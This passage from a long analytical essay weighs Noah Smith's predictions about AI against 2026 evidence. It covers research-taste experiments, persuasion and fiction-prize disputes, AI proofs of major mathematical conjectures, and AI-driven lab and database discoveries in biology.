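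Researchers also got a quick and reliable score for each thing they tried, which scientists rarely have. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which the Researcher wasn't told how the work would be scored and got no scores along the way. On these versions, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had still received scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would do against people in the same position. With only four problems, the fall could also be chance. But Smith's conjecture is about judgement from thin evidence, and these versions are closer to that than the main test is.

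Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

An AI labeller sorted 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found none with a component that didn't already exist in published research. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this isn't evidence of a human advantage. Most of the best work from both groups combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether the models or the experts are better at choosing problems, which may be the most valuable part of taste.

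In a separate experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier ones, and asked them to predict the scores. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. To measure this irreducible error directly, the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each.

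On a scale where lower is better, the unavoidable error was at least 0.21. Predicting that each experiment would score the same as the last would give an error of 0.61. The best models were about halfway between the two. People didn't take part, so their score is unknown, but the method finds the best possible score without assuming that human experts are near it. Forecasters can't use this method because it requires repeated runs, and events such as elections can't be repeated.

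### Recommending a film

Smith's example of a task with a ceiling was recommending films. Researchers can test for this ceiling by asking people to rate the same films again. If the ratings change, part of each rating reflects people's mood or the company they were in, and no recommender can predict that part from their tastes.

Suppose someone rates 100 films out of five stars and rates them again a month later. Half of the ratings stay the same and half move by one star, so the average squared change is 0.5. If passing moods add equal noise to both sets of ratings, each set accounts for half of that change. Even the best recommender would then have a squared error of 0.25, or a typical error of half a star. A recommender that is typically wrong by a full star has a squared error of 1, so better predictions could remove at most three quarters of it.

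Inconsistent ratings therefore limit how accurately anyone can predict a person's taste, but the limit is the same for a friend and a machine. Smith's conjecture also requires the most thoughtful friend to be close to that limit already. That seems doubtful, since a streaming service can compare what someone watched with the records of millions of other people.

The same noise would also hide a better recommender from the viewer. Suppose a new one picks films that this viewer likes 0.2 stars more on average. Mood changes a single evening's rating by half a star, so the viewer would probably not notice the improvement. Over 100 evenings, good and bad moods mostly cancel out, so the effect of mood on the average shrinks to about 0.05 stars. The improvement would then be clear in the records.

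Repeated ratings can show that a ceiling exists and roughly where it is. Finding out whether human advisers have reached it would also require measuring how well they predict the same ratings.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which AI changed more opinions than humans did would not refute it, because someone who says they have changed their mind about a tax hasn't acted against their interests.

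A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to a human or an AI persuader and measure whether they give up something they value, such as money. The human persuaders would need to be skilled, or at least paid for success. Researchers can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings, so the stakes have to be small. People may be easier to persuade when they have little to lose.

The experiment would also have to be large. If human persuaders succeed with 10 per cent of people and AI succeeds with 12 per cent, researchers need nearly 4,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With a few hundred in each group, they would usually find no statistically significant difference, even though AI was persuading a fifth more people.

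Persuasion plausibly has a ceiling, because some people won't hand over their money whatever anyone says. But that ceiling could be well above what the best salesperson achieves, and no evidence so far shows that human persuaders are near it.

### Writing

The most discussed evidence about fiction in 2026 came from the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose judges chose five regional winners from more than 7,800 entrants. In May, two days after the organisers announced the winners, a writer said on social media that one of the winning stories looked AI-generated. Another user ran the story through a detector made by Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-written.

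Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026) extended the check to every regional winner since 2012. The company reported strong signs of AI in three of the five winners from 2026 and one of the five from 2025. If Pangram is right, experienced judges unknowingly preferred AI-written stories to thousands of others.

By contrast, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, was satisfied that the 2026 winners had not used AI to write their stories. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, explains that the foundation interviewed them and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It chose not to use AI detectors, partly because it did not have the writers' consent and partly because detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own.

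The literary magazine Granta, which published the winning stories, asked Claude about the story that had started the dispute. Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize after multiple entrants* quotes Claude's answer that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This is weak evidence because a chatbot can give a confident opinion about a text without being able to identify its source reliably. Granta's publisher said that the truth might never be known.

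Pangram's strongest evidence is that it found no such signs in the 65 winning stories from 2012 to 2024, five a year. If the detector wrongly flagged more than about 4.6 per cent of human stories of this kind, it would probably have flagged at least one. At that rate, the chance of wrongly flagging three or more out of five is less than one in a thousand.

That calculation assumes that human writing in 2026 is as easy to recognise as it was before. It may not be, because people who read a lot of AI-written prose can pick up its habits. The older stories had also been online for years, so the detector may have learned from them as examples of human writing. The drafts the foundation examined are a different kind of evidence, although a determined cheat could fake them. Neither Pangram's figures nor the foundation's review settles who wrote the stories.

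Even if AI did write three of the five winners, this wouldn't show that it writes better than people, because nobody knows how many of the entries were AI-written. If half were, and they were as good as the rest, AI would write three or more of the winners half the time. If only a tenth were, that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time, and the result would suggest that judges preferred the AI's work. Someone also had to choose which story to submit and may have rewritten parts of it, so a prize doesn't measure the model's ability alone.

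Blind comparisons are a better test. Readers judge stories written to the same brief without knowing which are by AI, and the researchers know how each one was produced. The result still depends on the choice of readers, since some now recognise and dislike the habits of AI prose, while others enjoy them. A ceiling would be especially hard to recognise in fiction, because there is no perfect score for a story. The dispute over the prize is about whether AI can write as well as a good human author, and provides no evidence that either has reached a limit.

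## Has AI become superhuman at mathematics, and for the reason Smith gave?

By November 2026 AI was superhuman at solving mathematical problems that people had already stated. It had settled questions that the best mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. It wasn't superhuman at everything mathematicians do, and it was still poor at explaining its results. Smith's prediction about mathematics came true within months, but a computer's speed, memory and breadth explain only part of what happened.

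### The evidence in March

Smith's main evidence was the Erdős problems, a set of more than a thousand questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and now listed on a website. In the version Asia Times republished, Smith quotes a report that AI tools had helped move about 100 of them to the "solved" column since October 2025. The tools helped mostly by searching the literature. In many other cases, an LLM combined existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two, it found an original proof with little human input.

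Smith conceded that these weren't the hardest or most interesting problems in mathematics. Terence Tao, whom he quoted at length, explained that the list has a few famous problems and many obscure ones, and that AI was solving the easiest of the obscure ones. Tao suggested applying 20 techniques to 1,000 problems to see which ones worked. No mathematician would spend a career on 20,000 attempts that mostly fail, but an AI can make them all, and none of them has to be clever.

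Smith also cited Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system based on its Gemini model, which had solved four Erdős problems by itself and contributed to publishable papers. He gave an example from theoretical physics too, where AI had shown that particles can interact in a way that physicists had assumed was impossible. Smith also cited an essay by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who expected AI to make mathematicians much more productive but didn't expect it to automate their research soon.

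Smith went further than Litt, writing that AI would eventually be better than Tao at mathematics "because it's a computer, and computers are inherently good at math". This is a weak reason, because computers had been good at arithmetic for decades without proving much on their own. Someone looking for a proof has to choose among a huge number of possible arguments, and fast arithmetic doesn't help them choose. A better reason is that computers can check formal proofs, and speed helps most when answers are easy to check.

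### From May to November

The first major result came eleven weeks after Smith's essay. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon writes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems in April, and hadn't expected AI to solve it a month later.

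In July AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that a quantity called the Jacobian is non-zero at any point near which the map is reversible. If the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map must then reverse it across the whole space.

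Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a three-dimensional polynomial map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The map is like a spiral staircase seen from above, where each small stretch of stairs covers its own patch of floor but steps on different storeys lie over the same spot. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Claude Fable 5 was working on the problem during the football World Cup final on 19 July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with separate proof-checking software the next day. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

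OpenAI followed in August with solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Smith reported on Noahpinion that Litt, whom he described as a prominent sceptic, had just conceded a major bet about what AI could do in research mathematics. Litt still thought models couldn't do some kinds of high-quality research, but he expected them to be able to soon.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that it can, at least if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The case without such a force remained open.

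OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing to produce the 166-page solution, which builds on an approach by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the problem with Alpöge, disagree about who deserves credit for the rest. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

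On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems from nearly every branch of mathematics. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. In the New York Times article *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'*, Bumiller (2026) reports that some mathematicians had been close to solving the same problems after years of work. Tao told her that he was "numb to what would have been jaw-dropping events for me a year ago".

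Later that month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

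The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its easiest version, which is about how many primes there are up to a number n. Suppose each number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number these chances predict by not much more than the square root of n.

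A few weeks earlier, AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10^16, that is about 10^14, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 10^8, ignoring smaller factors. Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A commenter on Aaronson's post linked to an announcement that a person might have found a far shorter proof several months before. If so, the AI proof would be weaker evidence of superhuman ability, but people would still have failed for decades to resolve the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures.

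These results made the assessment in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* out of date. That article, written after the May announcement, said AI was "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". But the results don't show that AI can solve every problem a mathematician can. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems for the October release, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore made progress on at most about 9 per cent of them.

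*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* sets a stricter standard. It defines a "vastly superhuman" system as one that could produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem a human mathematician could have solved in ten years. The October figure can't show whether AI meets this standard, because nobody knows how many of the 3,600 or so remaining problems a person could solve in ten years.

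### How AI solved the unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is the best case for examining what AI and people each contributed, because mathematicians fully understand the proof and OpenAI published an abridged record of the model's reasoning.

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

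Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a longer distance that occurs in many directions, instead of the distance between neighbouring points. For example, going 1 step across and 8 up covers a distance of √65, and so does going 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Counting every direction, there are 16 such moves. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives each point away from the edges 16 partners, which makes about 8n pairs.

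Other distances give even more moves, such as √1,105, which gives 32 because 1,105 has three suitable prime factors (5, 13 and 17) where 65 has two. But the number of partners still grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement.

The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until there are about 10^71 points, but any fixed δ above zero disproves Erdős's conjecture.

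Each point on Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from more complicated number systems, in which each number corresponds to a point in a many-dimensional space. It then projected the numbers in a limited region of that space onto a plane. Certain shifts within the system always move a projected point by exactly one unit, so each shift creates more pairs of points one unit apart.

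A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose a number system of size f supplies A^f points and gives each of them B^f partners, where A and B stay the same as f grows. Then n = A^f, and the number of pairs is:

½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × n^(1 + ln B / ln A)

If A is 1,000 and B is 2, the exponent is about 1.1 no matter how large n gets. The hard part is finding number systems that keep A and B fixed, with B above 1. Number theorists had already built suitable ones for other purposes, but few people working on the geometry would have known about them.

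People therefore supplied the problem and most of the theory. OpenAI ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced this proof in one attempt, without a mathematician guiding it. OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the explanation, and outside mathematicians checked the argument. Nine of them wrote a shorter version. Sawin noticed that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. The group also traced the main ideas to earlier papers that the model's write-up did not cite.

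Experts had a good reason to miss the idea. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives the same result as Erdős's grid for any system, so changing the system looks pointless. The model instead kept the region the same size and made the system more complicated. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to find a counterexample and had thought of this approach, but found it "very scary" because such constructions are hard to follow and often fail.

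### Speed, breadth or insight?

Most of this supports Smith. Bloom lists four things a person needed to find the counterexample: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős believed, confidence that other number systems might help, and enough knowledge of an advanced part of number theory. If one good mathematician in ten had each of these, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would have had all four. The model had the necessary knowledge and could spend any amount of time on an idea that would probably fail.

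Melanie Matchett Wood goes further. She believes the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do that. On her account, AI's advantage was that it could give expert attention to a question that experts wouldn't have worked on.

A later experiment adds to the case for persistence. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, all based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the leading models when Smith wrote. The agents worked on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and it drafted 22 pages around the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. A model from March could therefore reach the main idea if it worked for long enough. However, the researchers already knew that AI could solve this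 problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would work on other problems.

One of Smith's readers, Marian Kechlibar, explained why breadth might matter so much. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rests on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample to the theorem would produce a strange kind of elliptic curve, an object from a different part of mathematics. Mathematicians rarely notice such links because each knows only a small area well. In August Smith added that every new mathematical idea had always needed to fit in one person's head, a limit AI doesn't have.

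But speed can't easily replace a deep idea. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If a hint consists of k yes-or-no choices, someone without it could try all 2^k possibilities. Each added choice doubles the work, as each added delivery did in the routing example, so more speed soon stops helping. A fast enough machine can do without a short hint, but if a proof requires a long one, the machine has to be good at guessing which ideas are promising, which is much of what people mean by insight.

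Gowers thinks the unit distance proof needed only a few hints, the first of which was to look for a counterexample. He at first misunderstood the news, thinking AI had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that AI had disproved it, since a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also bet that AI would soon produce solutions that nobody could dismiss this way.

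The Jacobian conjecture was probably one of them, even though the answer was again a counterexample. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Tao's calculation for a typical map of degree seven, the same degree as the counterexample. Such a map consists of three polynomials with 120 coefficients each, or 360 numbers to choose. Its Jacobian can have 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero, so the 360 numbers have to satisfy 1,329 equations. Trying only ten values for each number would mean checking 10^360 maps, far too many for any computer. Tao concluded that the model was very unlikely to have found the example by brute force.

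The counterexample turned out to have an idea behind it. Four days after the announcement, David Speyer published a geometric explanation that uses the lines that touch a curve. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended it with help from Claude. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, tried to work out how someone could have found a counterexample without AI. His paper, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), uses only very elementary mathematics. But he already knew that a counterexample existed, which nobody had known for the previous 87 years.

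*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to a related conjecture might exist. ChatGPT found one without further help, and Claude Fable 5 then found a simpler one. ChatGPT did the mathematics, but a person had given it a valuable hint by telling it where to look and what sort of answer to expect.

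Speed and memory also don't easily explain the rate of progress. AI already had both advantages in March, when it was solving obscure Erdős problems, and eight months later it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Higher spending explains some of the difference, as the bill for Navier–Stokes shows, but by then developers had also released much better models that could reason about harder problems. Smith had allowed for this when he exempted mathematics from his ceiling conjecture. Still, better reasoning is a different explanation from the combination argument, which requires only human-level reasoning.

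Some experts still think AI lacks a kind of originality. Smith quotes Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who says it may be that "LLMs can't jump", and others who think AI combines known results well but can't make truly new leaps. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says of the unit distance proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave part of an interview with Tao the heading "AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper".

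Elliptic curves may be an example of this limit. Each curve has a rank, which measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. But neither humans nor AI have answered the deeper question of whether ranks can increase forever. This is only one problem, though, and people have failed to solve it for much longer than AI has.

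Other mathematicians who have worked closely with AI disagree with Zahavy. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning on unit distances and found that it had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many fields, then worked methodically on the right one. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sahai writes in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) that the systems he has used produce "beautiful new ideas" and do much more than impressive calculations.

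Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a leap. Frey's observation joined two existing subjects, and mathematicians still regard it as a great insight, so the fact that AI joins existing ideas doesn't prove that it lacks insight. A clearer test would be whether AI can build a new theory that people then use on many other problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain one, but nobody could tell in November. Aaronson expected people to take years to work out the ideas in its 17.4 million lines of code.

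Published successes can also make AI look more insightful than it is. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't include the times a model has claimed a proof and been wrong. If a model produces a thousand bad ideas for every good one, people who see only the good one will think it has excellent judgement. Lean helps people discard the wrong proofs, but it doesn't show how many there were.

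### What is left for mathematicians

Most mathematicians who wrote about these results thought people's main task would be to understand them. Harvard FAS's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports a talk in which Tao said that mathematics, so hard for people, was "almost the easiest task for AI to do". He said proofs had always been scarce and AI was ending that scarcity. But AI solved problems in a way that didn't produce human understanding, and it still couldn't write a good textbook.

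In October, for example, OpenAI released more mathematics from its model than readers could absorb, and people had to do the slow work of explaining it. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are already well known. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty and of spreading its 372 results over 719 documents. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the documents and complete their citations.

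Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, thinks it would be a mistake to take the answers without the understanding, because people who lack it can't work out which questions they need to ask. This argument is practical as well as a defence of mathematicians' curiosity, since someone who asks an AI the wrong question may get a correct proof of a useless result.

Sahai gives a higher-stakes example, in which an AI designs a huge fusion power plant using principles no person had thought of and proves that the design is safe. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, so somebody still has to judge whether the real plant will behave like the model. Sahai wants society to train many more mathematicians for this kind of work. He accepts that AI might judge such questions too, but then people would be making enormous decisions for reasons none of them understood.

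Mathematicians find it harder to change roles because universities mostly reward them for proving things. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which would show why an argument works and how someone might have thought of it. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) complains of an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems, and would rather use it to support the mathematical community. At Harvard, he returned to his idea of trying a method on a thousand problems at once, which he compared to testing a drug on a thousand patients.

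*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), which summarizes a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, says people would also choose promising questions, provide key ideas and check whether AI's results are reliable. People may not keep these tasks. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems, explain results or build theories will be disappointed. Gowers expects AI to become good at most of these soon. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, rejects the idea that anything about human creativity is inherently non-mechanical.

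Smith argues that mathematicians can keep their jobs even if AI is able to do them. In August he estimated that academic mathematicians in the United States together earn at most $4 billion to $5 billion a year, which he compared to what Americans spend on Halloween candy. Most of them are paid mainly to teach, and little of their research has an industrial use. Society already funds that research because people value human understanding of mathematics, and he expects a richer society to keep paying for it. The argument works for mathematics because the research is cheap and understanding is much of the point. In most other sciences, people also want practical results, such as a drug or a material that works.

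## Is AI speeding up the rest of science?

AI has sped up parts of the work in many sciences, and scientists who use it publish more. The evidence doesn't yet show that sciences outside mathematics and computing are making discoveries faster overall, but Smith expects them to. He thinks better science is the main reason to build superintelligence despite its dangers, because he believes science done by people alone was slowing down.

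### Why science had slowed

In the version Asia Times republished, Smith writes that discovery was "hitting a wall" before AI. Scientists had already made many of the easy discoveries, new ideas cost more to find, and the world wasn't producing enough researchers to compensate.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat long-run economic growth as the product of two things:

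growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers rises and growth does not, research productivity must have fallen. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of US researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. By this measure, the number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Over the same period, growth in what the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital slowed by a factor of less than two. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year.

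"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found falling research productivity in particular fields. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Productivity has fallen by about 5 per cent a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 per cent of the companies in the study.

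These figures measure percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips have become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so one more doubling now adds far more transistors than the first one did. It isn't obvious why that should take the same number of people. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their results show that it takes many more scientists to keep the economy growing at the same rate, not that a scientist today learns less in a year than one did in 1930.

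At the 5 per cent annual decline they found, research productivity halves about every 14 years, so a single doubling from AI would make up for only about 14 years of decline. Growth would then slow again unless AI kept improving or companies kept adding more of it.

One possible cause of the slowdown is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that researchers must learn before they reach the edge of their field. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that each generation can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly. Longer study leaves less time for research, and specialists have to work in teams because none of them knows enough alone. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at an older age and that research teams were growing, as the theory predicts. Smith adds that Nobel laureates are getting older,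 but concedes in a footnote that this may simply be because the queue for the prize is longer.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on LessWrong, replies that other explanations fit the same data. A car that burns more fuel without going faster might be climbing a hill or have a failing engine. Similarly, scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive, or good ideas may face more obstacles to becoming products. The cause matters a great deal to Smith's argument because an AI that knows every field would relieve the burden of knowledge but wouldn't repair a wasteful funding system or get a factory built.

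### How AI could help

Smith thinks AI can work on problems that people neglect. Scientists choose questions that interest them or might make them famous, and there are only so many scientists, so dull questions go unanswered. AI doesn't get bored. He argues that many small results can add up to a large advance, as he thinks they have in Chinese technology, and that a few turn out to be important by accident, as penicillin and X-rays did.

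Trying many methods on many problems works best in mathematics, where a failed attempt uses only some computing. In a laboratory, every attempt uses up materials and often someone's time, so trying 20 methods on 1,000 problems could be far too expensive. Outside mathematics, AI is best suited to answering neglected questions for which the data already exist.

AI can also connect fields that people study separately. Smith points out that a physicist who can barely keep up with research on solids has no time to read about plasmas. A Google paper he cites describes how the company's Gemini model used theorems from geometry to make progress on questions about algorithms. This is the most direct answer to the burden of knowledge, since one system can draw on both subjects. In most sciences, though, such a connection is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

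Routine work is the easiest part to speed up. Researchers already use AI to search the literature, write code, make charts and check drafts. In one of Google's examples, Gemini, used as a hostile reviewer, found a serious flaw in a cryptography proof that human reviewers had missed. The economist John Cochrane uses AI to find mistakes in his papers, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather has described many ways it speeds up his work. One of Smith's readers, who claimed to be the world expert in their field, reported working more than ten times as fast as before. These accounts are good evidence that AI helps the people who give them, but they can't show how much faster a whole field is moving.

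Finally, an AI can run experiments in a closed loop. It proposes an experiment, a machine carries it out, and the AI uses the results to design the next one. Smith's main example comes from biology, and the people who ran the experiments published the details.

### GPT-5 and the protein experiment

Smith introduces the experiment as Google's work, but the AI was OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI connected it to an automated laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

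Alexus Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe using GPT-5 to find ways to make a protein more cheaply without living cells. In this method, scientists break cells open, keep the extract that contains the cells' protein-making machinery, and add DNA with the instructions for the protein they want. The mixture also needs salts, sugars, energy sources and other chemicals, which interact in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots tested them in trays of 384 tiny wells. The protein glows green, so a machine could measure how much each mixture had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch, and the cycle ran six times.

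The cheapest mixture cost 40 per cent less per gram of protein than the best previously published one. The saving came partly from a cheaper mixture and partly from a higher yield. The new cost per litre below follows from the other two figures in its column:

| | Previous best | Cheapest new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per litre of mixture | $1,676 | about $1,283 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
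| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of this saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the previous best mixture's cost. The new mixtures contained less of both, but GPT-5 couldn't vary those amounts because the robots added the same amounts to every well. It could choose the other ingredients, whose cost fell from about $144 to $79 per litre. That drop of about $65 is roughly a sixth of the total saving per litre.

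The higher yield is harder to attribute. GPT-5's choice of ingredients affected it, but after the third round the human team also improved the cell extract and changed the DNA design. At the same point they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper describing the previous best mixture. Performance then jumped, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

GPT-5 still made useful scientific choices. Before it saw the earlier paper, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made the previous record possible. People bought whichever of its suggestions were commercially available, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Only two of its 480 tray designs had fundamental errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake filled every well with only glucose and ribose, so the tray made no protein.

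The experiment also doesn't show that the new recipes work for proteins in general. When the team tried one recipe on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the savings apply to one protein and one production system, and that people still had to improve the procedure and handle the chemicals.

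Smith illustrates the speed of the experiment with a post by Ole Lehmann, who wrote that a researcher might test 20 or 30 combinations in a good month, while this system tested 6,000 in each round. Lehmann called that about 150 years of laboratory work in a few weeks. Whether the arithmetic is right depends on how many rounds he was counting:

| Mixtures tested | At 20 a month | At 30 a month |
|---|---|---|
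| 6,000 (one average round) | 25 years | about 17 years |
| 29,527 (six main rounds) | about 123 years | about 82 years |
| 36,000 (everything tested) | 150 years | 100 years |

The 150-year figure is correct for the whole project at the slower human rate, but not for a single round. The project took six months, though the last three rounds took only two months.

The comparison is misleading even with the right number of rounds. A person who could test only 20 mixtures a month would not plan to test 36,000, but would pick a few promising ones or use robots as well. Most of the 150 years comes from robots testing faster than people can by hand, and Ginkgo's robots would have been just as fast if people or a simpler computer program had chosen the mixtures. To measure what GPT-5 added, researchers would have to compare it with people or a simpler program using the same laboratory and the same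 number of tests. Alexus Smith and colleagues instead compared their results with an earlier published record.

The experiment supports Smith's combination argument in one respect, because no person could have studied the results of tens of thousands of mixtures and written out detailed plans for thousands more in each round without a computer. But the question suited this approach unusually well, because the ingredients were known, a robot could do the mixing, and the result was a single number. A biologist trying to find out why a disease starts has none of these advantages.

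### The search for new enzymes

The most publicised biological discovery by AI in 2026 came from existing data. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a previously unnoticed system in viruses that infect bacteria. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours ten people work in a year, though an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's.

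Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) places the search in a tradition of discoveries that began when somebody noticed something odd in nature. A heat-tolerant enzyme from bacteria in a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of the standard method of copying DNA. CRISPR, now the leading tool for editing genes, began as a strange repeating sequence in bacterial DNA. Databases hold far more such sequences than biologists have time to examine, so searching them is a good example of the neglected problems Smith had in mind.

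The agents started with more than 200,000 enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that they picked 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed these to 20, and wrote a report on each. The system Anthropic announced combines such an enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles the part of CRISPR that stores its guide sequences, which direct it to a particular piece of DNA.

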